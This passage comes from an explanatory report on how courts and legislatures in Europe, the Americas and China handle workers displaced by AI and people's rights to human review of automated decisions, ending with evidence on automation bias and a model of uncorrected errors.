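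The judge held that an employer's interest in cutting a post it no longer needs prevails over the employee's interest in keeping it if the business need is real and caused the dismissal. The employer must also prove that it couldn't place the employee elsewhere, a requirement Italian lawyers call *repêchage*. The designer lost her case. All the other suitable posts were filled, and she had no experience in software development or cyber intelligence.

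The judgment barely supports the headlines calling this the first dismissal because of AI, which the Italian legal journal Giustizia Insieme notes with some irony. The company was in deep trouble, and the same manager testified that its graphic design work later stopped altogether. Bellini and Nigro (2026), in *Ammesso l'impiego di sistemi di IA nella riorganizzazione aziendale*, observe that the judge recorded the use of AI as a fact but gave it little legal weight.

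A profitable company might also be able to justify such a dismissal. Italy's highest court accepts dismissals meant to make a business more efficient, even without a crisis, and judges cannot review whether the plan is wise. Bellini and Nigro doubt that this principle has no limits, since the Italian constitution protects private enterprise only so far as it doesn't conflict with social utility. Presutto (2026), in *Licenziamento e automazione intelligente*, argues for a duty to retrain, because *repêchage*, the duty to offer existing vacancies, does little for someone whose skills the software has just made redundant.

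Most employers in the United States don't need a reason to dismiss a worker. Under employment at will, either side can end the job at any time, unless the employer's motive is illegal, such as racial discrimination or retaliation for whistleblowing. Montana is the main exception among the states, and many union contracts require just cause. An insurer that dismissed 80 assessors at once would probably owe them 60 days' notice under federal law, but wouldn't have to justify its decision. Fisher Phillips' *Chinese Court Rules Employer Can't Fire Worker Because AI Took His Job*, from an American law firm for employers, warns clients against assuming they can dismiss workers this freely abroad. In Britain, for instance, tribunals check whether the employer followed a fair process and genuinely considered alternatives.

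### A software robot in Las Palmas

Six years earlier, a judge at a labour court in the Canary Islands had taken a line close to the Chinese one, in Juzgado de lo Social Nº 10 de Las Palmas de Gran Canaria's *Sentencia 470/2019* (2019). Lopesan, a hotel management company, had employed an accounts clerk since 2006, and her job included chasing and reconciling payments. In December 2018 the company licensed a program that did both, running from 17:15 to 06:00 and around the clock at weekends. The company dismissed her in March 2019. According to the law firm Garrigues, it argued that automation made it more competitive and more efficient at repetitive tasks.

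The judge ruled the dismissal unfair. The company hadn't shown any real difficulty that dismissing the clerk would help to overcome, and he rejected its forecasts of a decline in tourism because a dismissal needs a present cause. *El despido de una trabajadora para sustituirla por un robot es improcedente* (Esteban and del Águila Barbero, 2019) reports that he also wrote that automating merely to cut costs reduces the right to work in order to expand the freedom of business.

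That seems to conflict with the judge's own account of the law, in which technical reasons for dismissal don't depend on a company's financial results. *Robotization/automation and objective dismissal for technical reasons (Art. 52 c ET)* (2020), an article on the ruling, objects that it confines such dismissals to companies in difficulty. The ruling is from a court of first instance, so it doesn't bind other Spanish courts. In a case about a draughtsman whose tasks a company had automated, Tribunal de Instancia de Bilbao's *Sentencia 252/2026* (2026) stated the test differently, requiring an employer that relies on reorganisation to prove that it has emptied the post of content.

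The Las Palmas ruling affected how much Lopesan had to pay more than whether the clerk lost her job. In Spain, an employer can usually choose between reinstating an unfairly dismissed worker and paying her compensation. The clerk earned €57.59 a day, and the statutory formulas give about €14,700 for a valid dismissal of this kind and €28,300 for an unfair one, so Lopesan could still end her employment by paying about €13,600 more.

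In 2025, a Moscow court ordered a textile company to take back and compensate a purchasing manager it had dismissed, according to the OECD's *Russian Court Rules in Favor of Worker Replaced by AI*, a short entry compiled from press reports. The company had given her duties to AI, offered her shorter hours and less pay, and dismissed her when she refused. The entry doesn't give the court's legal grounds, so the ruling may have depended on how the company handled the offer.

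| Case | Who lost the job | What the judges examined | Lawful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Palmas, 2019 | Accounts clerk | Was the company in real difficulty? | No |
| Beijing, 2025 | Map data collector | Was the change unforeseeable and outside its control? | No |
| Rome, 2025 | Graphic designer | Was the reorganisation real, and was another post free? | Yes |
| Hangzhou, 2026 | AI quality supervisor | Was the change objective, and the offer fair? | No |

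### Three ways round the rule

If ten of the German insurer's 80 assessors resign or retire each year, and the insurer gives their files to software instead of hiring, no assessors are left after eight years and nobody has been dismissed. Convention 158 doesn't apply because it covers only termination by the employer. For the assessors this is about the gentlest way to automate, and a slow handover gives the insurer time to notice the software's mistakes. But the insurer doesn't have to check for them, and the people it would have hired lose out. Rules on dismissal don't help them, or the nearly one in six Chinese people aged 16 to 24 who couldn't find work in June 2026.

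AI can also take over a job gradually, for example by a fifth each year. The software might draft a claims assessor's letters in the first year, sort the files in the second, and decide the claims by the fifth. CBL Translations explains that in China redesigning a job doesn't count as abolishing it, so the employer can't dismiss anyone while a meaningful job remains. Under the Bilbao test, the employer would also have to wait until little of the job was left. An Italian employer could dismiss the assessor much sooner, because a post can count as abolished even if colleagues take over some of its tasks.

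Pay can fall gradually as AI takes over more of a job. If Zhou's employer had cut his salary by 10 percent a year, after five years he would have earned about 14,760 yuan a month, less than the 15,000 that the court found unreasonable. Chinese law requires his agreement to each change. An employee who has agreed to four cuts will find it awkward to call the fifth unfair, though a court could compare the reduced pay with the original contract.

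Contractors are the easiest to replace. An insurer that uses freelance assessors can stop sending them files, and most dismissal law doesn't apply unless a court decides that they were really employees. The Convention also lets countries exclude people on fixed-term contracts, although it requires safeguards against employers who use them to avoid the rule. The insurer could also close its claims department and buy the service from a firm that uses AI. German courts have long accepted outsourcing as a business decision. People whose claims the software rejects would be no better protected than if the insurer ran it.

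### The worker's fate and the machine's errors

Zhou's job was to stop a language model from giving people illegal or invasive answers. Whether AI could do this as well as he did mattered to everyone who used the product, but it played no part in the reported reasoning. The dismissal was unlawful whether the AI missed more bad answers than Zhou or fewer. In Rome, the manager who had taken over the designer's work testified that the AI tools produced high-quality results, and the judge did not need to compare the designer's work with theirs. The Juzgado de lo Social Nº 10 de Las Palmas de Gran Canaria found that the robot was handling 7 of Lopesan's 500 clients, although they were the largest, when the clerk was dismissed. That suggests the company acted early, but the judge's main concern was whether it had a good enough reason to save money.

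The rule concerns what happens to the worker, but it can still produce some evidence about the AI. An employer that claims AI now does the job can be required to prove it. Bellini and Nigro point out that a company could document the replacement by producing its prompts and the system's output, to show that the AI's work matches what the employee used to do. They see this as a convenience for employers, but the employee's lawyer could use the same files to show that it doesn't match. The German requirement to explain how the remaining work gets done could also reveal, for example, that two colleagues spend their evenings correcting the software, in which case the need for the assessor remains.

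Like the tests that the Créteil court ordered at Gisi, this only catches errors that somebody inside the company has to fix, so a wrongly refused claim is not caught if the customer never disputes it. Customers take no part in the assessor's court case, and the assessor, who may know exactly which claims the software gets wrong, is there to argue about a job or a payment.

The rule also takes effect late, because a court examines a dismissal only after the worker has gone, unless there are enough dismissals to require consultation. More than a year passed between the company's offer to Zhou and the publication of the appeal ruling, and the company was free to keep using the AI during that time.

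The rule can make replacement more expensive. The Chinese formula for unlawful dismissal is twice the ordinary severance of a month's pay per year of service, so an assessor with twelve years' service would receive 24 months' pay. The German rule of thumb for a social plan would give six. An employer facing the Chinese payment has more reason to keep and retrain experienced people, who can spot the machine's mistakes. But as with a social plan, the amount doesn't depend on how good the system is, and an employer who expects to pay it may hire fewer people.

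A court can also order the employer to take the worker back, as the Moscow court did. The employer can still leave the decisions to the AI, though, and give the worker other work.

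## Laws that forbid moving employees' duties to AI

New York State's Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government Act (LOADinG Act) forbids public employers to move duties that their employees now perform to an AI system. Employers can't avoid this by proving necessity, consulting staff or paying severance, so the rule is a ban rather than a duty to justify. The act protects employees' duties as well as their jobs, whereas a court that reinstates a dismissed worker usually leaves the AI system doing the work.

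### What New York forbids

The current text, on the website of the New York State Senate, puts the ban in the Civil Service Law and repeats it for schools and universities in the Education Law. It has two main parts:

- **Displacement.** The use of AI may not lead to the "discharge, displacement or loss of position" of employees. This includes partial displacement, such as a cut in pay, benefits or non-overtime hours.
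- **Transfer of duties.** A public employer may not hand over to an AI system any duties "currently performed by employees".

The ban on transferring duties goes further than dismissal law. If a New York county gave software the files of every claims assessor who retired, nobody would lose a job, but the county would still be transferring duties. A county might argue that nobody "currently" performs the duties of a post that has been empty for a year. No court or agency has yet interpreted "currently".

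The ban applies only to an "artificial intelligence system", as defined in the New York State Senate's text of the February 2025 amendments. The system must make predictions, recommendations or decisions that may "directly impact the public", meaning that the system controls or meaningfully influences activities affecting people's safety, welfare or rights. Decisions about benefits, hiring and policing count. The definition excludes basic calculations, basic automation and rule-based programs in which a set trigger starts a set action.

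This trigger suits consequential decisions better than the German one, which depends on whether a system can monitor staff. But MiDAS ran on fixed rules, and Robodebt's main error came from averaging income. A New York agency could argue that a similar program is basic automation or basic calculation and use it to replace its fraud investigators, even though it couldn't replace them with a learning system that made far fewer mistakes. A union would answer that a program that accuses people of fraud is doing more than basic automation or calculation.

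### Four laws in fourteen months

The fullest history of the Act is *New York's LOADinG Act*, published by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank that opposes the law. Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Assemblyman Steve Otis introduced the bill in June 2023 to make state agencies accountable for automated decisions. It had no clauses on jobs until Gonzalez added them on 3 June 2024, three days before both houses passed it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, and the legislature has amended it three times since.

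The texts of the four laws support that history's main claim that New York twice enacted and repealed its safeguards for the public while extending job protection to more employers.

| Became law | Human review and impact assessments | Whose jobs it protects | Which systems the job protection covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2024 | Both required, from December 2025 | State employees | Any software that automates or supports decisions |
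| 14 February 2025 | Both repealed | State employees, from July 2025 | AI systems |
| 19 December 2025 | Assessments restored, from December 2026 | Adds schools, public universities and community colleges | AI systems and other automated decision-making tools |
| 13 February 2026 | Assessments repealed again | Adds counties, cities, towns and villages | AI systems |

Neither set of safeguards was ever in force. The job protection expires on 1 July 2028.

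Only the 2024 law made human review a firm condition of using a system. The December 2025 version (New York State Senate, 2025) mentions human review only when describing which tools need an assessment, and the section it cites there merely requires agencies to publish a list. The amendments also narrowed some job protections. The 2024 law barred agencies from transferring employees' future duties, but the first amendment to the law deleted that clause. The latest amendment (New York State Senate, 2026) removed ordinary decision-making software from the ban. The Manhattan Institute covers the deletion of the clause on future duties but not the software change.

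The reason the safeguards disappeared isn't in the public record. Hochul often signs a bill after privately agreeing with legislative leaders to change it through a follow-up bill, as she has with about one in seven bills. In her memorandum on the first follow-up bill, Gonzalez mentioned concerns that parts of the law were unnecessarily burdensome.

The lost assessments were better than most. Under the original bill, New York State Senate's *Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government Act* (2023), an agency had to do the following:

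1. Evaluate whether the system could achieve its stated objectives, and test it for accuracy, bias and security.
2. Send the assessment to the governor and the legislature at least 30 days before launch, and publish it.
3. Repeat the assessment every two years, and before any change that might alter the system's results.
4. Stop using the system if the assessment found that it produced biased or discriminatory outcomes.

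The duty to stop, which Canada's scored assessments lack, applied only to bias, so a system that wrongly refused one claim in five from every group could have stayed in use. The agency also didn't have to compare the system with its own staff. It could black out parts of the assessment for a system that detected fraud, so people in Carmelita Colvin's position would have seen the least of the assessment.

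### What the state knew about its systems

On 3 April 2025, seven weeks after the first repeal, State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of the state's use of AI. It covered the state's general policy and four agencies, which deal with ageing, prisons, motor vehicles and transport. Agencies were already using AI to monitor prisoners' phone calls and catch fraud, according to Bay News 9 (2025). Route Fifty's *States explore uneven approaches to AI regulations* (2025) reports DiNapoli's warning that the state had no inventory of its AI tools. The state also had no process for checking whether agencies followed its policy on human oversight.

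The audit is evidence of how little New York knew when it dropped the assessments, since the state couldn't have listed the systems that needed them. The Manhattan Institute instead presents it as evidence that the state was slow to implement the Act's surviving transparency rules. That isn't quite fair, because the duty to keep an inventory started on 1 July 2025, after the audit, and the state's technology office has since published one.

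City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that New York City had only partly carried out the recommendations DiNapoli made in 2023.

### A managed transition or a freeze

Sponsors and unions describe the Act as a way to bring in AI without harming staff or the public. In the New York State Assembly's *Assembly Passes First in the Nation Legislation to Provide Oversight and Assessment*, Otis calls AI a great tool for improving services, as long as people stay in control of it. Mary Sullivan, president of the Civil Service Employees Association (CSEA), expects AI to "supplement, not replace" public employees. New York State United Teachers (2025) supported the extension to schools and local government and argued that human judgment must come before automation in decisions that could change people's lives.

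Experienced staff can protect the public by spotting a program's mistakes and by taking the work back if it fails, which Michigan couldn't easily do after laying off a third of its workforce. But this argument fits the original Act much better than the current one. The Public Employees Federation, another union, claimed that the 2024 bill prohibited AI in decisions on public assistance, but the bill only required human review of them. The current Act no longer includes that requirement.

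Critics think the law was always meant to protect jobs. The Empire Center, a New York think tank, quotes a union officer who told lawmakers in October 2024, "We need to protect workers from losing their jobs to AI systems." It also points to what earlier automation achieved. The state's office and clerical staff fell from about 43,400 in 1988 to about 14,700 in 2023. Automated tolling replaced about 2,000 toll collectors and, according to the Empire Center, improved air quality, safety and travel times.

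The Manhattan Institute adds that the ban on transfers prevents AI from taking over routine work such as intake, sorting and drafting, where it would save governments the most. Public employees get most of the benefit of the ban, while slower services affect millions of people who each lose too little to organise against it. The institute also expects agency lawyers to avoid even uses that are probably legal, because a wrong guess could bring a union complaint while caution has no downside for the agency.

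The critics exaggerate how much the Act covers. The institute claims that the Act stops AI from doing almost any task civil servants now do, but the definition excludes basic automation and anything that doesn't affect the public. One of the institute's main figures, a 14 percent rise in productivity among customer-support agents, comes from an assistant that helped people do their jobs, and a New York agency can probably still use such a tool. The critics are right that the Act limits savings, because an agency can use the time AI saves to clear a backlog but can't cut anyone's regular hours as a result.

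There is little evidence yet about which reading is more accurate in practice. The Manhattan Institute found no reported decisions under the Act and notes that complaints to the state's labour board usually stay private until the board decides them.

### The bots in Nassau County

The best-known dispute over AI in New York's public services didn't arise under the Act. In September 2025, CSEA filed a charge against the Nassau County District Attorney's Office with the Public Employment Relations Board, which decides public-sector labour disputes. The charge alleged that the office had used bots to enter case information without negotiating with the union. Employees had usually done this work at night, and Newsday reports that it had earned them overtime pay. Kris Kalender, the union's local president, said that the union wasn't against technology but that technology couldn't come at the expense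 of workers' rights or jobs. CSEA says that more than 200 members and supporters rallied against the bots in October.

The Act didn't cover counties at the time, so the union relied on its contract and on bargaining law. The Manhattan Institute thinks a similar charge could now rely on the Act as well. That is doubtful, for three reasons:

- The clause on partial displacement protects only non-overtime hours, so the lost overtime wouldn't count.
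- The supplier, SVAM, offers both AI and robotic process automation, according to Long Island Press (2025). Robotic process automation is software that repeats fixed steps, which the definition seems to exclude.
- Copying details into a case file may not influence what happens to anybody.

Bargaining law can apply when an employer moves employees' duties to software, however simple the software is. It also lets a union accept the change in return for benefits such as training or higher pay. The Manhattan Institute points out that unions can't bargain away the Act's protections, because those protections are a legal minimum. A union could still promise not to complain, but it couldn't stop an employee from trying to complain.

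### Stopping a system without testing it

Suppose a county office decides 100,000 benefit claims a year and its staff get 8 percent, or 8,000, wrong. If an AI system would get 3 percent wrong, banning it would lead to 5,000 more wrong decisions a year. If the system would get 15 percent wrong, the ban would prevent 7,000 errors a year. New York's law treats both systems the same way, and the county has no procedure for showing which one it has.

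A ban like this makes sense if nearly all the available systems are worse than the staff, or if testing them would cost more than it was worth. These conditions were more plausible for unemployment software in 2013 than they are for AI in 2026. A ban is at least simple to check, because a union can tell that a duty has moved without statistical expertise. If an agency instead has to prove that its system is accurate, it may choose a test that makes the system look better than it is.

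The ban can also fail to stop a bad system. The county could keep all its staff on full pay and have them confirm whatever the AI recommends. It would argue that employees still decide and that it has transferred nothing. A union might disagree, but no rule in the Act now requires the reviewer to have training or the authority to change the result. Or the legislature might create a new childcare grant. Since no employee currently performs the duties of administering it, AI could decide every application from the first day, without a test. The deleted clause on future duties might have prevented this.

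The expiry date makes the ban more defensible because it can work as a pause. Until July 2028, the county could run the AI on claims its staff have already decided and compare the errors, without transferring any duties. The Act doesn't require such tests, so lawmakers may know no more about these systems in 2028 than they did in 2024. If they extended the ban but exempted systems that had outperformed staff in a published test, the ban would become a duty to justify, one of the few that require evidence of how well the AI decides.

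### Brazil's missing law

Article 7 of Brazil's 1988 constitution gives workers a right to "protection in the face of automation, as provided by law", but Congress never passed that law. The Prosecutor-General sued over the omission. On 9 October 2025, the Supreme Court (Supremo Tribunal Federal) ruled unanimously in *Ação Direta de Inconstitucionalidade por Omissão 73* that Congress had breached the constitution, and gave it 24 months to act.

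The lower house had argued that it hadn't been idle, listing fifteen bills on the subject, the oldest from 1988. The Court held that introducing bills wasn't enough. During the hearing, Justice Cármen Lúcia recalled that she and Justice Luís Roberto Barroso, who wrote the leading opinion, had debated one such bill in the early 1990s.

The Court left the content of the law to Congress but reasoned that the law can't protect workers by limiting technological progress, because the constitution also promotes free enterprise and technological development. A ban like New York's would be hard to reconcile with that reasoning. The Court suggested training and stronger social protection instead, because people who lose jobs to automation often lack the skills for the new ones. Barroso gave the example of an Uber driver, who he said won't become a computer programmer.

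Training and benefits would help the worker but wouldn't keep a bad system out of use. The Prosecutor-General also argued that the clause protects health and safety, including from overload when people work alongside machines. A law based on that argument might do more, because it could make employers test a system's effect on workloads, as the Créteil court did in France.

Congress has until about October 2027 to pass the law and doesn't appear to have done so yet. The order has no provision for a missed deadline. The Brazilian article *Negociação coletiva como resposta à omissão do Congresso* examines whether unions and employers could fill the gap in the meantime through collective bargaining.

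### Proposals for private employers

In New York, Gonzalez and Senator Michelle Hinchey have proposed the Workforce Stabilization Act for private businesses. As the Manhattan Institute describes it, companies would have to complete an impact assessment before deploying AI, and a corporation that displaced more than a set number of employees through AI would pay a surcharge of 2 percent of its business income. A separate bill would make employers disclose whether AI or other automation caused a round of layoffs, but neither bill would forbid companies to move employees' duties to AI.

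The surcharge would affect companies unevenly. Suppose two companies could each save $13.5 million a year by replacing 150 employees who cost $90,000 each, enough to trigger the surcharge. A company with $400 million in business income would pay $8 million and still save $5.5 million, before the cost of the AI. A company with $2 billion would pay $40 million, so it would probably keep its staff. The surcharge would not depend on how well the AI did the work.

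## The right to have a person look again

New York's legislature repealed its human review requirement before it took effect, but people in the European Union and California have some rights to human review. This review happens after a machine's decision and takes much less staff time than meaningful human involvement beforehand. A lender that refuses 10,000 applications a year and has someone spend 15 minutes on each needs 2,500 hours of work. If it reviews only the refusals that applicants complain about, and 5 percent complain, it needs 125 hours.

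The drawback, as with the British rules, is that the person harmed by an error has to notice it and act. Carmelita Colvin did, but more than five years passed before a judge dismissed Michigan's fraud charge against her. A good right to review would have given her an answer within weeks.

### The GDPR and the AI Act

Under Article 22(3) of the GDPR, people can ask for human review when a company has made a solely automated decision about them on the basis of a contract or their consent. The company has a month to respond and can take two more if the request is complex. According to the EU data protection authorities' 2017 guidelines, the reviewer needs the authority and ability to change the decision, and should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything new the person supplies.

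Like the rest of Article 22, the right doesn't apply if a person took a meaningful part in the original decision. If a competent loan officer overlooked an applicant's payslip, the applicant therefore can't use this right to demand a second look.

The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and applicants may benefit from it, but they can't request it. Under Article 14, providers will have to design each system so that the people using it can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. Providers also have to help users stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

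Under Article 86, people seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask the organisation to explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even if a person made the final decision, so it covers the applicant with the overlooked payslip. But the Article doesn't require anyone to reconsider the decision, and it sets no deadline for the explanation. An applicant who learns that the software misread a job title would have to use another right, such as the GDPR's right to have inaccurate data corrected. Both Articles depend on the Act's high-risk rules, so they will probably have little effect before those rules start in December 2027.

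### Platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 gives people who work through apps much stronger rights, whether they are employees or self-employed. Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract. Platforms can't justify automating these decisions by showing that it is necessary, because the directive bans it.

Article 11 adds a right to review, which also covers decisions that software merely supported:

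1. The worker can ask for an explanation and a contact person to discuss the decision with. If the platform suspends an account or refuses a payment, it must give written reasons.
2. The worker, or a representative acting for them, can ask the platform to review the decision. The platform must reply in writing within two weeks.
3. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that isn't possible, pay compensation.
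4. The platform must also take steps to prevent such decisions in future, which can mean changing the system or no longer using it.

The last step is unusual because most rights to review end once someone has corrected the individual case. For example, Terry Carney's tribunal rulings cancelled Robodebt debts one at a time while the department kept averaging other people's incomes.

Platforms can reasonably object that they sometimes have to block an account immediately, for instance when a passenger reports an assault or a thief is using a driver's login. A company of Uber's size can keep someone on duty at night to make these decisions, but a small delivery firm would find that harder to afford.

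A directive binds governments, which had until 2 December 2026 to turn this one into national law. All but four countries missed the deadline, according to Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. The four appear to be Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania, according to Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, report that about 43 million people in the EU work through apps. Writing the day before the deadline, they counted only three countries with the required laws and reported that about half of the others were debating bills.

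Progress elsewhere has been slow. The German government was still drafting its law in May, according to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026). Poland's draft appeared only in the autumn, after months of waiting, according to Kowalik's *Polska zmaga się z unijną dyrektywą o pracy platformowej* (2026). In *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (2026), Szabová expected the main Czech provisions to start on 1 January 2027.

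The delay matters because workers generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their own country has implemented it. If an app closes a Berlin driver's account, the driver still has to rely on the GDPR and perhaps argue about whether anyone at the company took a meaningful part in the decision. On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to finish implementing the directive, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

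Laws that are passed late may also be weak. *A window of opportunity at risk*, an article on Germany, observes that the debate there has narrowed to who counts as an employee. The directive leaves much of its implementation to governments, so a government that focuses on employment status may do little to ensure that the person who closes an account has really looked at the case.

### California's human appeal

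From 1 January 2027, a business in California that uses automated decision-making technology for a "significant decision" must usually let people opt out beforehand. Significant decisions include those about loans, housing, education, jobs and health care. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) let a business skip the opt-out if it allows people to appeal to a human reviewer.

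The reviewer must know how to interpret the technology's output, consider whatever the person submits and have the authority to change the decision. The business must confirm receipt of the appeal within ten business days and respond within 45 calendar days, which it can extend to 90 if it explains why. That wait may be tolerable for a loan, but someone refused a flat by software may win the appeal long after the landlord has let the flat to somebody else.

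Most businesses will probably offer an appeal instead of an opt-out, which would require a second process for everyone who doesn't want a machine to decide. An appeal only requires reviewers for people who complain.

Another exception covers hiring and admissions. A business need not offer an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the technology only to assess how well someone would perform, and the technology "works for the business's purpose" and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. A similar exception applies to allocating work and setting pay. These are among the few rules that make human review depend on how well the system works. This is sensible, since people need review most where a system is often wrong. But the business judges its own system against its own purpose. Software that wrongly rejects half of the suitable applicants may still fill every vacancy, and so arguably works for the employer's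 purpose.

The rules apply to technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making, but they define this narrowly, as deciding without human involvement. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) would also have covered technology that substantially helps a person decide. The final version does not cover a system if a reviewer understands its output, analyses it with the other relevant information and can change the decision.

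Public agencies aren't businesses under the regulations, so the regulations wouldn't apply to a Californian version of MiDAS. They also wouldn't apply to most of an insurer's decisions on claims, because they exclude information that the state's insurance law already covers. One example in the regulations is a woman who claims for a fire at her home.

### No Robo Bosses

Californian unions wanted a law specifically on automated discipline and dismissal. Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025) reports that the first No Robo Bosses Act, SB 7, would have required human input into such decisions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025, objecting that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools", according to HR Dive.

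Senator Jerry McNerney tried again with a narrower bill, SB 947, which passed the Assembly 53 to 14 and the Senate 28 to 10, according to his office. Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that unions had by then warned that the fate of nine AI bills would affect their support for any presidential campaign, and that they won on seven. Newsom vetoed the other two, which would have protected health care workers.

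Under SB 947, which takes effect on 1 July 2027, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026). If it relies primarily on one, a human must corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the system's output if the human can't corroborate the decision or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employee then receives a written notice naming someone to contact and can ask for a description of the data the system used. Nobody has to reconsider the decision after that, so the Act requires human involvement but gives no right to human review.

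The Act also sets a low standard for the person who corroborates a decision. Suppose a warehouse scanner fails to record an employee's Tuesday shift, and the software recommends dismissing her for absence. The Act lets the reviewer corroborate the recommendation with the same data the software used, including the attendance record that wrongly shows her absent. An earlier version would have required an independent investigation, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. That would be excessive for a lateness warning, but before a dismissal someone should at least have to ask the employee where she was on Tuesday.

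The digests of the bill's successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show what else the legislature removed. Workers lost the right to sue for damages themselves, leaving enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. The rules on corroboration and notice no longer cover deactivation (closing a gig worker's account), though a clause on the burden of proof still mentions it. Those rules now protect "employees" rather than "workers".

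The civil penalty is $500 for each violation. If a proper check takes a manager two hours at $60 an hour, it costs $120, so an employer who considered only that penalty would save money by skipping the check unless the state caught at least 24 percent of violations. Skipping it is riskier under the Act because courts can also award punitive damages and order employers to stop, and because once someone shows that an employer used a system in a decision, the employer must prove that it complied or didn't rely primarily on the system.

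| Rule | Who can ask for review | What starts it | Time limit | What the reviewer can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | The person concerned | A solely automated decision based on contract or consent | One month, or up to three | Change the decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Nobody; the person affected can ask for an explanation | A serious decision based on a high-risk system | None stated | Explain |
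| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | The worker or a representative | A decision that software took or supported | Two weeks | Correct it or offer compensation |
| California's regulations | The person concerned, if the business offers appeals | A significant decision without human involvement | 45 days, or up to 90 | Change the decision |
| SB 947 | Nobody | Discipline or dismissal based primarily on software | Before the employer uses the output | Stop the employer from using the output |

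### How well people check machines

All these rules assume that a person can tell when a machine is wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) collected 41 policies that relied on this assumption. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some stressed that officials could depart from an algorithm's advice, and others demanded meaningful human input. In one set of 19 policies, 12 gave people a right to human review after a decision. Green concluded from the research of the time that people mostly can't do what these policies expect. The policies also let agencies and vendors escape responsibility for a bad algorithm, since they can point to the person who was supposed to catch its errors.

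Legislators have kept adopting such policies. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, writes that human review of AI output is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American government. Researchers have meanwhile run larger experiments, some on the kinds of decisions these laws cover.

In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some got advice from a system that discriminated and others from one programmed to be fair. Participants were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests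 ahead of fairness.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues measured AI's influence on human decisions in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025) by having 528 people choose job candidates for 16 occupations. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no AI recommendations or when the recommendations favoured no race. When the simulated AI favoured one race, they chose the candidates it favoured up to 90 percent of the time.

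Training doesn't remove the tendency to defer to AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a course on using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, which for one group contained deliberate errors in three cases. That group scored 73.3 percent on average, compared with 84.9 percent for the other group. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 7.3 to 20.7). The trial was small and used a model that newer ones have far surpassed, but the researchers inserted the errors themselves, so a better model would not have made them easier to spot.

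Some of the failure comes from how organisations set up the work. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people check an AI's suggestions in a labelling task. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions than those who didn't, presumably because agreeing saved them work. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. Participants sceptical of AI found more errors. A caseworker who has to write a page of reasons to overrule the software, but can approve its result with a click, has a similar incentive to agree.

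The broader evidence is less discouraging. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did slightly worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. But where people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination tended to beat both. Review can therefore be expected to help most where the reviewer is better than the AI, which an organisation can't know without comparing them.

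These experiments mostly resemble human involvement in making a decision rather than an appeal against one. The participants saw the AI's output while they were deciding, and nobody had told them it might be wrong. Someone who handles an appeal has a complaint and often new facts, which may make a large difference. In Medicare Advantage, the private health plans for older and disabled Americans, patients and their doctors appealed 11.7 percent of refused requests for treatment approval in 2023, according to KFF, a health policy research organisation. The plans fully or partly reversed 81.7 percent of the refusals they reconsidered. Not all of those refusals came from software, and people probably appeal when they have a strong case, but the figures show that reviewers do overturn decisions when somebody contests them.

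### The errors that nobody appeals

Together, those two percentages mean the plans reversed fewer than one in ten of their refusals. Most of the refusals that stood were never reviewed.

Suppose a system makes *N* decisions and gets a share *e* of them wrong. If a share *a* of the people it wronged appeal, and the reviewer corrects a share *c* of the errors in those appeals, the number of uncorrected errors is *N* × *e* × (1 − *a* × *c*).

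In the example of the county office that decides 100,000 benefit claims a year, the staff get 8,000 wrong and an AI system might get either 3,000 or 15,000 wrong. We assume that every error goes against the claimant. This makes the right of review look more effective than it would be, because hardly anyone appeals a mistake in their own favour.

| System's error rate | Wronged claimants who appeal | Errors the reviewer catches | Errors left standing |
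|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | None | None | 3,000 |
| 3% | 20% | 60% | 2,640 |
| 15% | 20% | 60% | 13,200 |
| 15% | 20% | 100% | 12,000 |
| 15% | 50% | 60% | 10,500 |
| 15% | 50% | 100% | 7,500 |

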